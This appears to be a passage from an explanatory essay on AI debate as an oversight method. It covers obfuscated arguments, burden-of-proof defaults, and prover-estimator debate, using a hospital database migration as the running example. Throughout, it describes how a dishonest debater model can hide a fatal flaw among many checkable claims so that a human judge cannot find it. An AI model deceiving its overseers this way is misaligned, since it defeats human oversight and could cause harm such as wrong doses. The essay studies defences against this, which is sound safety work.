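Their reason is that experts can be justified in being 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. An experienced administrator who can predict how a changeover will go, but can't prove it, might be no better than anyone else at finding the false step in an argument for a bad plan.

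If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, Barnes and Christiano want debate to get the model to tell people what those consequences are. But with an obfuscated argument, both models might expect a plan to do harm, and the judge could still have no way to confirm it.

### One false assumption among forty claims

Suppose the case for the hospital's plan assumes that every drug code means the same product in both databases. But somebody once reused one of the 20,000 codes for a stronger tablet, so some patients would get the wrong dose. Both models have seen many such databases and can tell that one code has changed its meaning, but neither can tell which. The proposer splits the assumption into 40 claims, each covering 500 codes. To check one claim, a pharmacist has to compare 500 entries with old paper catalogues.

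An honest critic who knows only that one of the 40 claims is false can give each claim just a 2.5% chance of being false. The proposer says each claim is almost certainly true, so the two sides differ by about 2.5 percentage points on whichever claim the judge picks, and checking it will probably favour the proposer.

The critic's honest probabilities also make its case look weaker than it is. The critic knows that at least one of the 40 claims is false, but a judge who treats the claims as independent and multiplies their probabilities of 97.5% gets a 36% chance that they are all true.

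Barnes and Christiano also met this difficulty, and changed the rules so that debaters estimate each claim assuming the earlier ones are true. The critic would then give the first claim a 1 in 40 chance of being false and the second a 1 in 39 chance. By the 39th claim the chance is 1 in 2, and the last claim must be false if the first 39 are all true. These estimates express the critic's view correctly, but they don't show where the error is. A judge who looked up the last 500 codes would still find nothing wrong 97.5% of the time.

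Random checks don't help much either. Suppose the judge starts 70% confident that the plan is good and knows that a bad plan would have exactly one false claim. If it checks five of the 40 claims and finds no error, its confidence should rise only to 73%. With 1,024 claims, five clean checks would raise it only to 70.1%.

### Steps that are harmless until combined

A plan can also fail even when every step works as intended. Suppose step 12 merges duplicate patient entries, which can bring an old prescription back onto a patient's list. Step 19 turns off warnings about duplicate prescriptions, because the transfer would otherwise set off thousands of them. Step 30 automatically reorders every medicine on the list. Together these steps can give a patient a double dose. The hospital could prevent this by dropping any one of them. Without step 12 there would be no duplicate, without step 19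 a warning would catch it, and without step 30 a nurse would notice it while reordering by hand.

Barnes and Christiano found a simpler version of this in their debates. A dishonest debater could make several correct claims that together suggested something false, and the honest debater had to pick one to dispute. They therefore added a question to each round about which answer is better *given* the claims made in it. A question like this would let the critic in the hospital example dispute the inference that the plan is safe because each of its 40 steps works.

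This rule helps a critic who has found the dangerous combination of steps. If the critic hasn't found it, the proposer can defend the inference by splitting it into smaller claims. A 40-step plan contains 9,880 groups of three steps, and the proposer could claim separately that each group is harmless. A critic who knows only that one of these claims is false has about a 0.01% chance of guessing which one.

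A computer might be able to examine 9,880 combinations, in which case the flaw would be hard to find but the argument wouldn't be obfuscated. But the number rises quickly with the length of the plan, and a plan with 1,000 actions has about 166 million groups of three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a realistic example from large software projects, in which a model submits a large change to a program and the program then fails in a way that neither that model nor the one reviewing the code can readily identify.

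### Debates where the problem didn't appear

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that obfuscation may be rare in practice. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued about and judged questions on science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time.

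Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Judges got the answer wrong in about 25 of the 154 debates between people, and the researchers classed only about one of these as hard to follow. The honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, which made this a much more common cause of error.

But reading comprehension gives a dishonest debater little opportunity to obfuscate. If it says that a character never left the ship, its opponent can find and quote the passage where she does. The hospital's critic could refute a false claim about what step 23 contains in the same way, but not one about how 40 steps will work together, because no passage in the plan gives the answer.

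Michael and colleagues list other differences from the physics experiments. Their judges could ask questions, and their debates had no tree structure. The earlier researchers also chose tricky questions to find the limits of debate. Michael and colleagues also warn that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily.

They hope that judges who face a debate too complex to resolve will at least report that they are unsure. That would prevent a confident mistake, but it depends on judges recognizing when a debate is too complex for them. In the debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

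### Can the critic point to the structure?

The critic could attack the structure of the proposer's argument instead of continuing to look for the false step. The critic could argue that it is suspicious to support a claim about drug codes with 40 separate claims that nobody can easily check, since a proposer with a sound plan might have given a simpler reason.

Barnes and Christiano considered two signs that might identify an obfuscated argument. The first is that the argument doesn't reflect the debater's real reason for its belief, but an honest debater may also have to replace its intuitions with steps that a layperson can follow. The second is that the argument is long and fails if any one of many claims is false, but this was also true of their honest argument trees.

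An expert might still sense that something is wrong, just as an experienced physicist can feel that one approach to a problem will be messier than another. In the discussion under the post, Barnes and Christiano's side accepts that debating the argument's structure is the obvious next step, but doubts that a debater could turn such a feeling into an argument that holds up. The tactic still fools the judge if the critic suspects a flaw but can't explain why.

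*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to find evidence for the suspicion. In the prime-factor case, the critic can multiply two primes it chose, give the product to a copy of the proposer that hasn't seen the debate, and ask whether a particular interval contains a factor. Since the critic knows the answer, it can show that the proposer is only pretending it can solve such problems.

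The copy could say that it doesn't know, and according to the post's discussion, there is no proof yet that this should count against the proposer in the original case. For some problems, the critic also can't create realistic test cases whose answers it knows. The hospital's critic could plant a reused code in an invented database, but if that database looked different from the real one, the proposer could be honest about the invented database and still bluff about the real one.

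A comment on the same post suggests, more hopefully, that obfuscation may be possible only in circumstances that people can learn to recognise. The error has to be spread thinly over many claims, which may be hard to do without self-contradiction outside special cases like prime factors. A reply adds that many arguments are only weakly obfuscated, so a critic with more computing time than the proposer could find the flaw. Both are conjectures, but they suggest giving the critic extra time before concluding that nobody can find the error.

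### Checking the whole argument

The judge doesn't need the critic to locate the error if the argument is short enough to check completely. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge can understand, and then quote from each other. The reply was that this works and is probably close to how people would run debates in practice, but limits debate to arguments short enough to write out.

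Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that, for software, this would require the model to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. They consider this a significant sacrifice, because debate was supposed to spare everyone from producing and reading such documentation.

The sacrifice might be worthwhile for the hospital. If a pharmacist needs two hours to check a group of 500 codes, checking all 40 groups would take 80 hours, a modest amount of work to avoid dangerous doses. At two hours each, checking 1,024 claims would take 2,048 hours, about a year of one person's work.

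A checker also makes mistakes, and a longer argument gives it more chances to make them. If it wrongly objects to 1% of true claims, it would raise about ten false alarms on an obfuscated argument with one false claim among 1,024, in addition to any correct objection. It would also raise about ten on a sound argument of the same length, so if one objection were enough for rejection, nearly every long argument would be rejected. The hospital would have to recheck each alarm before acting on it.

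### Whether language models do this

As of October 2026, no published test appears to have measured how often language models produce obfuscated arguments or win debates with them. The closest work is *When Debate Fails*, in which Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, in a form of debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to counter obfuscation. One model breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true.

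The models never learned to play well. In the main experiment, the estimates were right only about 60% of the time and didn't clearly improve. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou kept the arguments short to save computing time. They didn't build a test set with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, so their results don't show whether a more capable model would obfuscate.

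A proper test would need errors that the experimenters can locate and the debaters can't. Prime factors are one source, since experimenters who multiply the primes themselves know which interval contains them. For a test closer to the hospital's plan, experimenters could reuse one drug code in a simulated database, tell both models that a code had changed but not which one, and count how often the judge approved the plan. They could then train the proposer to win and see whether it starts spreading its arguments over more claims.

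## Who should win when no flaw has been shown

A debate can end with the critic insisting that a plan contains an error, though nobody can say where it is. The judge still has to accept or reject the plan. The *burden of proof* determines which side loses when the debate leaves the matter unsettled. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) explains that a party that bears this burden for a claim will fail to establish it without the kind of argument or evidence the burden requires.

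### Two debates with the same transcript

Suppose two hospitals, Northside and Southside, are each debating a plan to move their prescriptions to a new database. Both proposers rely on the 40 drug-code claims described earlier, each of which covers 500 of the 20,000 codes.

At Northside all 40 claims are true. The critic knows this, but it gains only when the judge rejects the plan, so it says there is an error somewhere in the 40 claims but it can't tell where. At Southside one claim is false because somebody reused a code. The critic knows that something is wrong but can't find the code, so it honestly says the same thing. Both proposers reply that every claim is almost certainly true. In each case the judge picks four claims at random, and a pharmacist checks them against the old catalogues and finds no mistake. Four random checks will find no mistake every time at Northside and 90% of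 the time at Southside.

When they do, the two transcripts can be identical, even though the judge should accept one plan and reject the other. A more intelligent judge with only the transcript would do no better, because the difference between the hospitals isn't in it.

Under the rules they used, Barnes and Christiano could reliably tell such debates apart only by checking enough steps of the honest argument to be sure that none was wrong.

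### What each default gives away

Under the rule "accept unless somebody shows a flaw", the judge approves both plans and is wrong at Southside. A proposer who expects this rule can win with a flawed plan if nobody can find the flaws, and it can make them harder to find by splitting its argument into more claims.

Under the rule "reject unless the proposer shows that the plan is sound", the judge rejects both plans, which is a mistake at Northside. This rule also lets the critic win with a doubt so vague that it applies to every plan.

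Either side can therefore try to benefit from the judge's ignorance. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) cites Gaskins's complaint that much public argument now has the form "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Gaskins thought skilful lawyers use the burden of proof to direct such arguments against each other.

The damage depends on how many plans of each kind reach the judge. Suppose 700 of 1,000 plans are sound and each of the other 300 has one false claim among its 40. Four random checks expose 30 of the flawed plans. The other 970 plans look alike, and the default decides them all:

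| | Accept unless somebody shows a flaw | Reject unless the proposer shows soundness |
|---|---|---|
| **False acceptances** | 270 | 0 |
| **False rejections** | 0 | 700 |
| **Total cost if both errors cost 1** | 270 | 700 |
| **Total cost if a false acceptance costs 9** | 2,430 | 700 |

Accepting is the better default as long as a false acceptance costs less than about 2.6 times as much as a false rejection.

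Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the stricter default for their debate protocol: the critic wins if neither side can locate a flaw. They accept that the protocol will reject some true claims, because it can't distinguish true from false when an argument depends too delicately on its individual steps. This may be tolerable in training, where a proposer that keeps losing with a delicate argument has a reason to look for a sturdier one, if one exists. But a hospital that must decide on one plan by Friday may not get a second argument in time.

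Lawyers divide the burden of proof into the *burden of production*, which is the need to provide evidence for a claim, and the *burden of persuasion*, under which a claim fails unless the arguments for it prevail over those against it. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, also describe a distinction between a global burden, which stays with one side throughout, and local burdens, which arise when someone makes a particular claim during the dispute.

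A debate could use both. The proposer would have the global burden of showing that the plan is good enough, and a critic would have the local burden of supporting any specific claim, such as that step 23 drops the flag on daily totals. This would deal with many false objections, but not with the critics at Northside and Southside, who don't object to any particular step. The amount of evidence needed to shift a burden also matters. Pigliucci and Boudry note that in a murder trial, the prosecution may have to disprove self-defence even if the suggestion of it is flimsy. Under a rule like that in the hospital's debate, a critic could oblige the proposer to verify 20,000 codes by making one vague statement.

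*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* explains that in policy debate, a form of American school and college debating, the team that proposes a plan has to prove its case but gives the final speech in return. Neither team may introduce new arguments in the closing speeches. These rules would protect a proposer from a last-minute accusation, but they wouldn't help the proposer at Northside, who can't answer "there is an error somewhere" any better in the last speech than in the first.

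### How many checks would settle it

If the judge can't tell the plans apart by listening, it can keep checking. With a 70% chance that a plan is good and one false claim in every bad plan, the judge's confidence after *n* clean checks should be:

P(good | *n* clean checks) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × (40 − *n*) / 40)

| Clean checks | Confidence that the plan is good |
|---|---|
| **0** | 70% |
| **4** | 72% |
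| **10** | 76% |
| **20** | 82% |
| **30** | 90% |
| **40** | 100% |

If accepting a bad plan is nine times as bad as losing a good one, the judge needs to be 90% confident that the plan is good, which takes 30 checks that find no flaw. At two hours each, those checks take 60 hours of a pharmacist's time. Checking the remaining claims would take another 20 hours and remove the doubt, so the hospital might as well check them all.

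To reach 90% confidence, the judge has to check about 74% of the claims however long the argument is, so an argument with 1,024 claims requires 759 checks. The judge needs fewer checks when bad plans contain more false claims. If ten of the 40 claims in every bad plan were false, five clean checks would raise the judge's confidence to about 92%. Random checks are therefore good at catching careless plans with many mistakes but poor at catching a plan with one hidden mistake.

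After 29 clean checks, the judge is just below the 90% threshold, so it rejects every plan, including all 700 good ones. After 30, it accepts all 700 good plans along with 75 bad ones. So the threshold also doesn't mean that the hospital will reject nine good plans for every bad one it accepts.

A laboratory that trains a proposer may not need a threshold. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that courts have to make practical decisions, whereas the aim of a critical discussion is often just to change someone's degree of belief. A laboratory could use the judge's degree of belief as the reward. With four checks, a sound plan would always earn 0.72, while a flawed one would earn 0.72 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, or about 0.65 on average. This would give the proposer only a weak reason to prefer sound plans, and any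 trick that made flawed plans seem slightly more convincing could cancel it.

Another possibility is to deduct points from the critic for each check. Barnes and Christiano deducted a small part of debaters' scores for choosing where the debate went next, because dishonest debaters could otherwise keep returning to the same question forever. A similar deduction could distinguish the two critics. Suppose the critic loses 0.01 points for each check and wins 1 point only if a check finds an error. The critic at Southside knows that an error exists, so it can expect to find it after about 20 checks, for a net gain of about 0.8 points. The critic at Northside knows that it would only lose points by checking.

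If the critic declined to buy any checks, the judge could accept the plan without calling in the pharmacist. But this works only if the critic knows whether there is an error and the hospital is prepared to finish the search. Finding one error among 1,024 claims would take about 500 checks on average. The judge would also have to ignore the critic's willingness to pay until a check found something. Otherwise a dishonest critic could buy a few checks to make its doubts look sincere.

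### What a critic's silence is worth

Until now the critic has always objected. Suppose instead that it speaks only when it can point to a fatal flaw, and let *d* be the chance that it finds one if the plan has one. If it says nothing, the judge's confidence should be:

P(good | silence) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × (1 − *d*))

If a critic would find a fatal flaw 95% of the time, its silence raises the judge's confidence that the plan is good from 70% to about 98%. If the critic would find the flaw only 10% of the time, its silence raises that confidence to only about 72%. Four random checks that find nothing also raise it to about 72%, because they too miss 90% of bad plans. For silence to raise the judge's confidence to the 90% threshold, the critic must be able to find at least 74% of fatal flaws.

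Textbooks often list reasoning from silence as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some versions are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that under certain conditions, failing to find a good argument for a hypothesis should lower one's belief in it. The main conditions are that, as the number of good arguments for the hypothesis increases, the hypothesis becomes more probable and people become less likely to miss all of those arguments. Here the hypothesis is that the plan has a fatal flaw. An obfuscated argument nearly breaks the second condition, because the critic will probably find nothing whether or not there is a flaw.

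Eva and Hartmann discuss the objection that both sides can use the same reasoning, which matters a great deal for debate. The proposer can say that nobody has found a flaw in the plan, and the critic can reply that nobody has proved it sound. Eva and Hartmann agree that someone who considers only one of these failures is usually ignoring relevant evidence.

When the proposer hasn't proved a plan sound and the critic hasn't exposed a flaw, the judge can take both failures into account if it knows how often each side would have succeeded. Suppose the judge starts out 70% confident that the plan is sound, and neither side ever succeeds when it is wrong. If the proposer can prove 20% of sound plans to be sound and the critic can expose 60% of flawed ones, the judge's confidence should rise to 82% when both fail. If the proposer can prove 80% and the critic can expose only 10%, it should fall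 to 34%. The judge should lean against the side that was more likely to succeed if it was right.

Economists reach a related conclusion about arbitration. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994), an arbitrator hears two interested parties but can't verify how much each of them knows, and so can't assume that a silent party is hiding something. The best decision rule then depends on how well informed the parties are. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) found that hearing both parties was strictly better than relying on the arbitrator's own investigation, even when the arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were. The advantage came from being able to allocate the burden of proof effectively.

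Training a critic to win rejections undermines this source of evidence. Suppose the critic that finds 95% of fatal flaws also invents an objection to 95% of the plans in which it has found nothing. The judge could still be 98% confident in a plan that drew no objection, but only about 36 plans in 1,000 would draw none. For the rest, a judge who couldn't tell the invented objections from the real ones should be 69% confident, almost the same as before hearing the critic.

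The judge could instead treat the critic as silent unless it names a checkable flaw that would be fatal if real. "There is an error somewhere" would then count as silence, and so would a page of complaints about the night staff. This recovers some of the lost evidence, since a critic who wants a rejection would normally show a fatal flaw if it had one. But the judge still needs to know *d*, the critic's detection rate. If it thinks *d* is equally likely to be 95% or 10%, silence should raise its confidence only to 83%, which is below the threshold.

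A hospital could estimate *d* by planting fatal flaws in old plans that worked and counting how many the critic finds. But people plant the kinds of flaw they can think of. Suppose the critic finds 95% of ordinary flaws but none that an obfuscated argument conceals. If a fifth of flawed plans have concealed flaws, a judge can be 91% confident in a plan when the critic finds nothing. If half do, the judge can be only 82% confident. Training can raise that share, because flawed plans with concealed flaws are the ones that judges accept. The hospital would have to repeat its test for each new proposer, and might still overestimate the critic.

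Rewarding the critic for conceding might lead it to stay silent more often. A comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* points out that a critic in propose-critique-decide has no reason to concede unless it earns something by doing so. Suppose an invented objection wins 25% of the time and a true one 80%. If conceding earned 0.4 points, the critic would concede on sound plans and speak up about flaws it could demonstrate. It would also concede at Southside if a vague warning won only 25% of the time, so the judge would have to remember that a concession means only that the critic can't demonstrate a flaw, and the plan may still have one.

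### Replies that amount to admissions

A debater who does speak also reveals something by what it leaves unanswered. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied how a listener should interpret this in *Debates and Decisions*. In their model, five aspects of a question each favour one of two debaters, and the listener wants to side with whichever debater has at least three. The debaters know all five aspects and can't lie, but they can only mention aspects in their own favour, and the listener has time to hear only two arguments.

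Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many of the 32 possible combinations of aspects would lead the listener to the wrong answer. If one debater spoke alone and won by showing any two aspects in its favour, the listener would be wrong in ten combinations. If the debater had to show two aspects from the group 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5, the listener would be wrong in four. When both debaters made one argument each at the same time, the best rule gave the equivalent of five mistakes. When one spoke first and the other replied, the best rule gave three.

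Under one of these best rules, if the first debater shows that aspect 1 is in its favour, only a reply about aspect 2 wins. A reply about aspect 3 loses, even though it is just as true and carries just as much weight. The listener should think there is a 20% chance that the first debater is right after a reply about aspect 2, and a 75% chance after a reply about aspect 3. The chance is higher after aspect 3 because the second debater would have answered with aspect 2 if it could.

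People seem to read replies this way without being told to. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. Their opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and they could reply with equally good evidence about Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners take a reply about a distant city as an admission that the city closer to the opponent's example favours the opponent.

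Suppose the critic in the hospital's debate says that step 23 drops the flag on daily totals. If step 23 does read the flag, the proposer can quote the instruction that reads it. If the proposer talks about the successful trial run instead, the judge can infer that the instruction probably doesn't exist, even if everything the proposer says about the trial is true.

The same reasoning applies to critics. Glazer and Rubinstein describe an earlier model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a speaker can present only one of several equally informative signals. Under the best rule, the listener ranks the signals and takes the choice of a later one as an admission that all the earlier ones were unfavourable. Debate rules could likewise rank types of objection by severity and have the critic lead with the most serious one it can support. If the critic led with the night staff's training, the judge would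 then take that as an admission that it could not show any wrong doses.

Such inferences are sound only if the debaters know the rule. Irving and colleagues note that competitive debaters lose points for failing to answer all of their opponent's arguments, whereas a debater in their own game needs to find a flaw in only one. That debater may leave a point unanswered because it is already winning on another, and a judge would be wrong to treat this as an admission.

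Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule is a table of which reply answers which argument. The table has no obvious pattern, and nobody has one like it for a 40-step plan. Rules simple enough to explain can perform badly. When the rule could refer only to whether a city was in the Far East, the best version that allowed a reply led to seven mistakes, compared with the four a listener would make after hearing only one side.

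The hardest condition to meet is that the debaters know everything. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the listener can then avoid mistakes completely. One debater claims that three aspects are in its favour, and the other wins only by proving one of those claims false. This is "accept unless somebody shows a flaw", and it works because the opponent can always find a false claim. If the opponent could recognise a false claim only 10% of the time, a debater with two aspects in its favour could falsely claim a third and win 90% of the time. At Southside, the critic isn't conceding anything by failing to name the bad code, because no critic could have named it.

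### Rejection has a cost too

High stakes alone don't justify rejecting every plan that nobody has proved safe. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, makes a similar point about criminal trials. High stakes make both wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions worse, and if both harms grow in the same proportion, the balance between them doesn't change. He compares the law with medicine, where nobody would choose a treatment by a rule that it is better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to operate on one healthy one. A doctor considers how likely the illness is and how the treatment affects people with and without it.

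For the hospital, the cost of rejection depends on how long the old system will stay in use. Suppose the hospital gives 100,000 doses a month. The old system gets 50 of them wrong, and a good plan would reduce this to ten, so each month of delay costs 40 wrong doses. Suppose a bad plan would cause 360 extra wrong doses before anyone noticed. If wrong doses are all that matters, then:

- If a rejected plan can come back in one month, a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection. The judge should be 90% confident, which takes 30 clean checks.
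- If it can come back in three months, 75% confidence is enough, which takes nine checks.
- If it can come back only after nine months, 50% is enough. The judge is already 70% confident and should accept the plan without any checks.

A judge who always rejects when in doubt assumes that delay does very little harm. Pigliucci and Boudry call a burden of proof *prudential* when it depends on one mistake being more harmful than the other. Their example is the precautionary principle, which puts the burden on whoever says that a new policy is harmless. They warn that people misuse the principle when they ignore the prior probability of harm, and that this can paralyse public policy. If 99% of the hospital's plans were good, the judge would be well above a 90% threshold before the debate began, and "there is an error somewhere" would be no reason to change its mind.

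Arguments against a plan may also have too much influence simply because they are negative. In *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, Spiegler modelled debates about several issues and found that arguments against an option influenced the outcome more than arguments for one. Some arguments against both the existing system and a comprehensive reform still ended up favouring the existing system.

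The default also changes which plans the judge sees. Kaplow argues that a burden of proof should be set with regard to how it affects people's behaviour before any case arises, since the prospect of liability deters harmful acts but the risk of mistaken liability discourages good ones. A strict default could similarly deter a proposer from hiding flaws, but it could also teach the proposer to offer only small, easily proved plans, such as moving one ward's records a year, even when a larger plan would prevent far more errors.

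One default for the whole plan is probably too crude, because some steps are much easier to undo than others. If a test conversion on a spare copy of the database goes wrong, the hospital can delete the copy, so the judge can let that step go ahead unless somebody shows a flaw. But if erasing the old database by mistake would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay, the judge needs to be 99% confident before allowing it, which in the example means checking all 40 claims. The judge also has to consider what a step does to people, since restoring yesterday's records can't undo a dose that a patient has already swallowed.

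The hospital could also try the plan on one ward. If a bad plan would cause only 36 extra wrong doses there, and refusing the trial would lead to 40 by delaying a good plan for a month, the judge needs to be only 47% confident in the plan to allow the trial. But the trial might reveal very little about the reused code. If the ward uses 500 of the 20,000 codes, there is about a 2.5% chance that the reused code is among them. A trial without problems would leave the judge 71% confident, so the decision about the other wards would still need separate checks.

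## Prover-estimator debate and the demand for stable arguments

A critic who can't find the flaw in an argument may still have a good idea of how likely each part is to be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to use that knowledge. Its rules let a critic defeat an obfuscated argument (one with a flaw that neither side can feasibly find) without locating the flaw, but some sound arguments also lose under these rules.

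Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proposed an earlier answer to the same problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. One debater writes out a complete argument step by step, the other names one step that it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They proved that the honest debater can always win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Under suitable assumptions, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The guarantee covers a model that proposes a plan and then argues at length that the plan will work. But the argument must be written out in full, so that a patient person could check it from beginning to end. Recursive debate is meant to avoid that work by expanding only the branch in dispute. Most of the argument is then never written, and a dishonest debater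 can leave the error somewhere in the unwritten part.

### The moves of the game

In prover-estimator debate, the proposer becomes a *prover* and the critic becomes an *estimator*. A debate goes like this:

1. The prover makes a claim, such as that the plan is safe, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right.
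3. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. It can also say how they are connected, for example that exactly one of the four is false.
5. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong. This becomes the new claim, and the debate goes back to step 2.
6. When the claim is simple enough, a human judge decides whether it is true.

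In older forms of recursive debate, the critic chose which subclaim to attack, so it lost if it couldn't find the false one. In prover-estimator debate, the prover chooses and has to find a mistake in the estimates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a *pull request*, a proposed change to a program that is reviewed before it goes into use. Under the older rules, a reviewing model might claim that one function returns a wrong value because of a fault in a library, a package of ready-made code. The coding model might then cite the library's documentation, and the reviewer might reply that a different version is installed. This works because the reviewer knows what is wrong, so the judge only has to look up the version.

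A code reviewer often can't locate the bugs but can tell from the code's structure where they are likely and ask for tests. In prover-estimator debate, the prover has to supply enough tests to make it likely that the code works, even if no single test proves much. If the prover submits tangled code that fails for reasons neither model can identify, the estimator assigns low probabilities to the prover's claims. The prover can't locate the bugs either, so it can't reliably identify which of those probabilities is unreasonable.

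### What a lying estimator pays

The prover earns or loses points in each round, and the estimator's score is the exact opposite. Before the first split, the prover earns more the more closely the estimator's probability agrees with its answer. After that, each round's average reward is:

reward = weight × direction × (new estimate − old estimate)

The direction is 1 if the prover called the old estimate too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The new estimate is the claim's probability, calculated from the estimator's latest figures for the subclaims. In the last round, the judge's decision replaces the new estimate. The weight grows by a fixed factor each round, so the judge's decision counts most.

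Suppose the hospital's plan has four teams of four pharmacists compare every converted dose with the old record overnight. Each team can work with any three of its members, and any three teams can finish by morning. The prover truthfully claims that the pharmacists will finish by then. The weights are 1/8 for the initial reward, 1/4 after the first split, 1/2 after the second and 1 for the judge's decision.

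An honest estimator with all this information assigns a probability of 100% throughout. The prover gets only the initial 0.125, because there are no mistakes to point out.

A lying estimator might give the claim only 40%, which reduces the initial payment to 0.05. The prover says that 40% is too low and splits the claim into four, one for each team being ready. To support the 40%, the estimator now needs a 60% chance that at least two teams will not be ready, which is possible only if it gives at least one team no more than a 70% chance of being ready.

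The prover picks that team, says that 70% is too low, and splits the claim again into one subclaim for each member. If the estimator gives a 30% chance that at least two members will be missing, it must give at least one member no more than an 85% chance of turning up. The prover picks that member. The judge checks the rota and her file and decides that she will be there, so the prover earns 0.15.

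The estimator could have told the truth sooner, but that wouldn't have saved it anything:

| When the estimator stops lying | Initial payment | After first split | After second split | Judge's decision | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **It never lies** | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.125** |
| **At the first split** | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | **0.20** |
| **At the second split** | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | **0.20** |
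| **It never stops** | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | **0.20** |

The lie shrinks from 60 points to 30 and then 15 further down the argument, but the weight doubles each time, so the estimator loses more by lying than it saved on the initial payment.

### Winning without finding the flaw

At Southside, the hospital where somebody reused a drug code, the prover claims that none of the 20,000 codes has changed its meaning. Both models can detect that this is false, but neither can identify the reused code. The weights are the same as before.

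The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0%, so the prover gets no initial reward. The prover says that 0% is too low and splits the codes into four blocks of 5,000. The estimator replies that exactly one block contains the reused code and that each block is equally likely to be the one. Each block therefore has a 75% chance of being clean, but they can't all be clean. This agrees with the original 0%, so the prover gets no reward.

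It picks a block and splits it into four smaller ones of 1,250 codes. The estimator gives each of these a 1 in 16 chance of containing the reused code, which again agrees with its earlier figure. The prover picks one, says that the estimate of 93.75% is too low, and a pharmacist checks the block. Fifteen times out of 16 it is clean and the prover earns 0.0625. The other time, the prover loses 0.9375. Its average reward is:

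(15/16 × 0.0625) − (1/16 × 0.9375) = 0

Saying "too high" only reverses the signs. The prover would have earned 0.125 by admitting at the start that a code had changed, so it does better by telling the truth, even though the estimator never found the changed code.

Under earlier debate rules, the critic's honest doubts about each claim were too small to persuade a judge. Prover-estimator debate rewards the prover only for assessing the claims more accurately than the critic did, which the prover cannot do.

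The calculation is easy because every block is equally suspicious. For the general case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that suitable estimates exist whatever the prover does. They start with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If a test based on the prover's abilities can tell the estimates from the truth, they adjust the estimates to reduce the difference, and they repeat this until no such test works. The number of adjustments is limited, so the final estimator isn't hopelessly more complex than the prover.

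However, nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but a laboratory would still have to find one by training.

### Stable and unstable arguments

The lying estimator lost the argument about the pharmacists because its big lie required fairly big errors lower down. Other arguments would let it spread the lie over many tiny errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments with a condition called *stability*.

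Let *z* be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let *z*′ be a random set of answers in which each one has a chance of at most *ε* of being wrong. The errors may be connected in any way. A split is *ρ-stable* if, for every *ε* and every such *z*′:

P(conclusion from *z*′ differs from conclusion from *z*) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

If an estimator is off by at most one percentage point on every subclaim, it is off by at most *ρ* points on the conclusion. The protocol multiplies the weight by *ρ* each round to match.

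The claim about the four teams has a *ρ* of 2, because two of the four have to fail before the conclusion changes. For the earlier claim about the majority of 99 published papers, *ρ* is the number of supporting papers divided by the number a critic would have to overturn. If 66 papers support the claim, the critic would have to overturn 17, so *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 support it, overturning one is enough, so *ρ* is 50.

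Three versions of a 40-step plan show how much the structure matters. In the first, all 40 steps must succeed. In the second, each step has a backup, and the plan fails if any step and its backup both fail. In the third, the plan survives up to four failed steps. The middle columns assume that failures are independent, and the worst case lets them coincide or stay apart in whatever way makes the plan most likely to fail.

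| | Chance of success if each part is 99% reliable | If each part is 98% reliable | Worst case at 99% | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 40 steps must succeed** | 66.9% | 44.6% | 60% | 40 |
| **Every step has a backup** | 99.6% | 98.4% | 60% | 40 |
| **Any 36 of 40 steps are enough** | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 92% | 8 |

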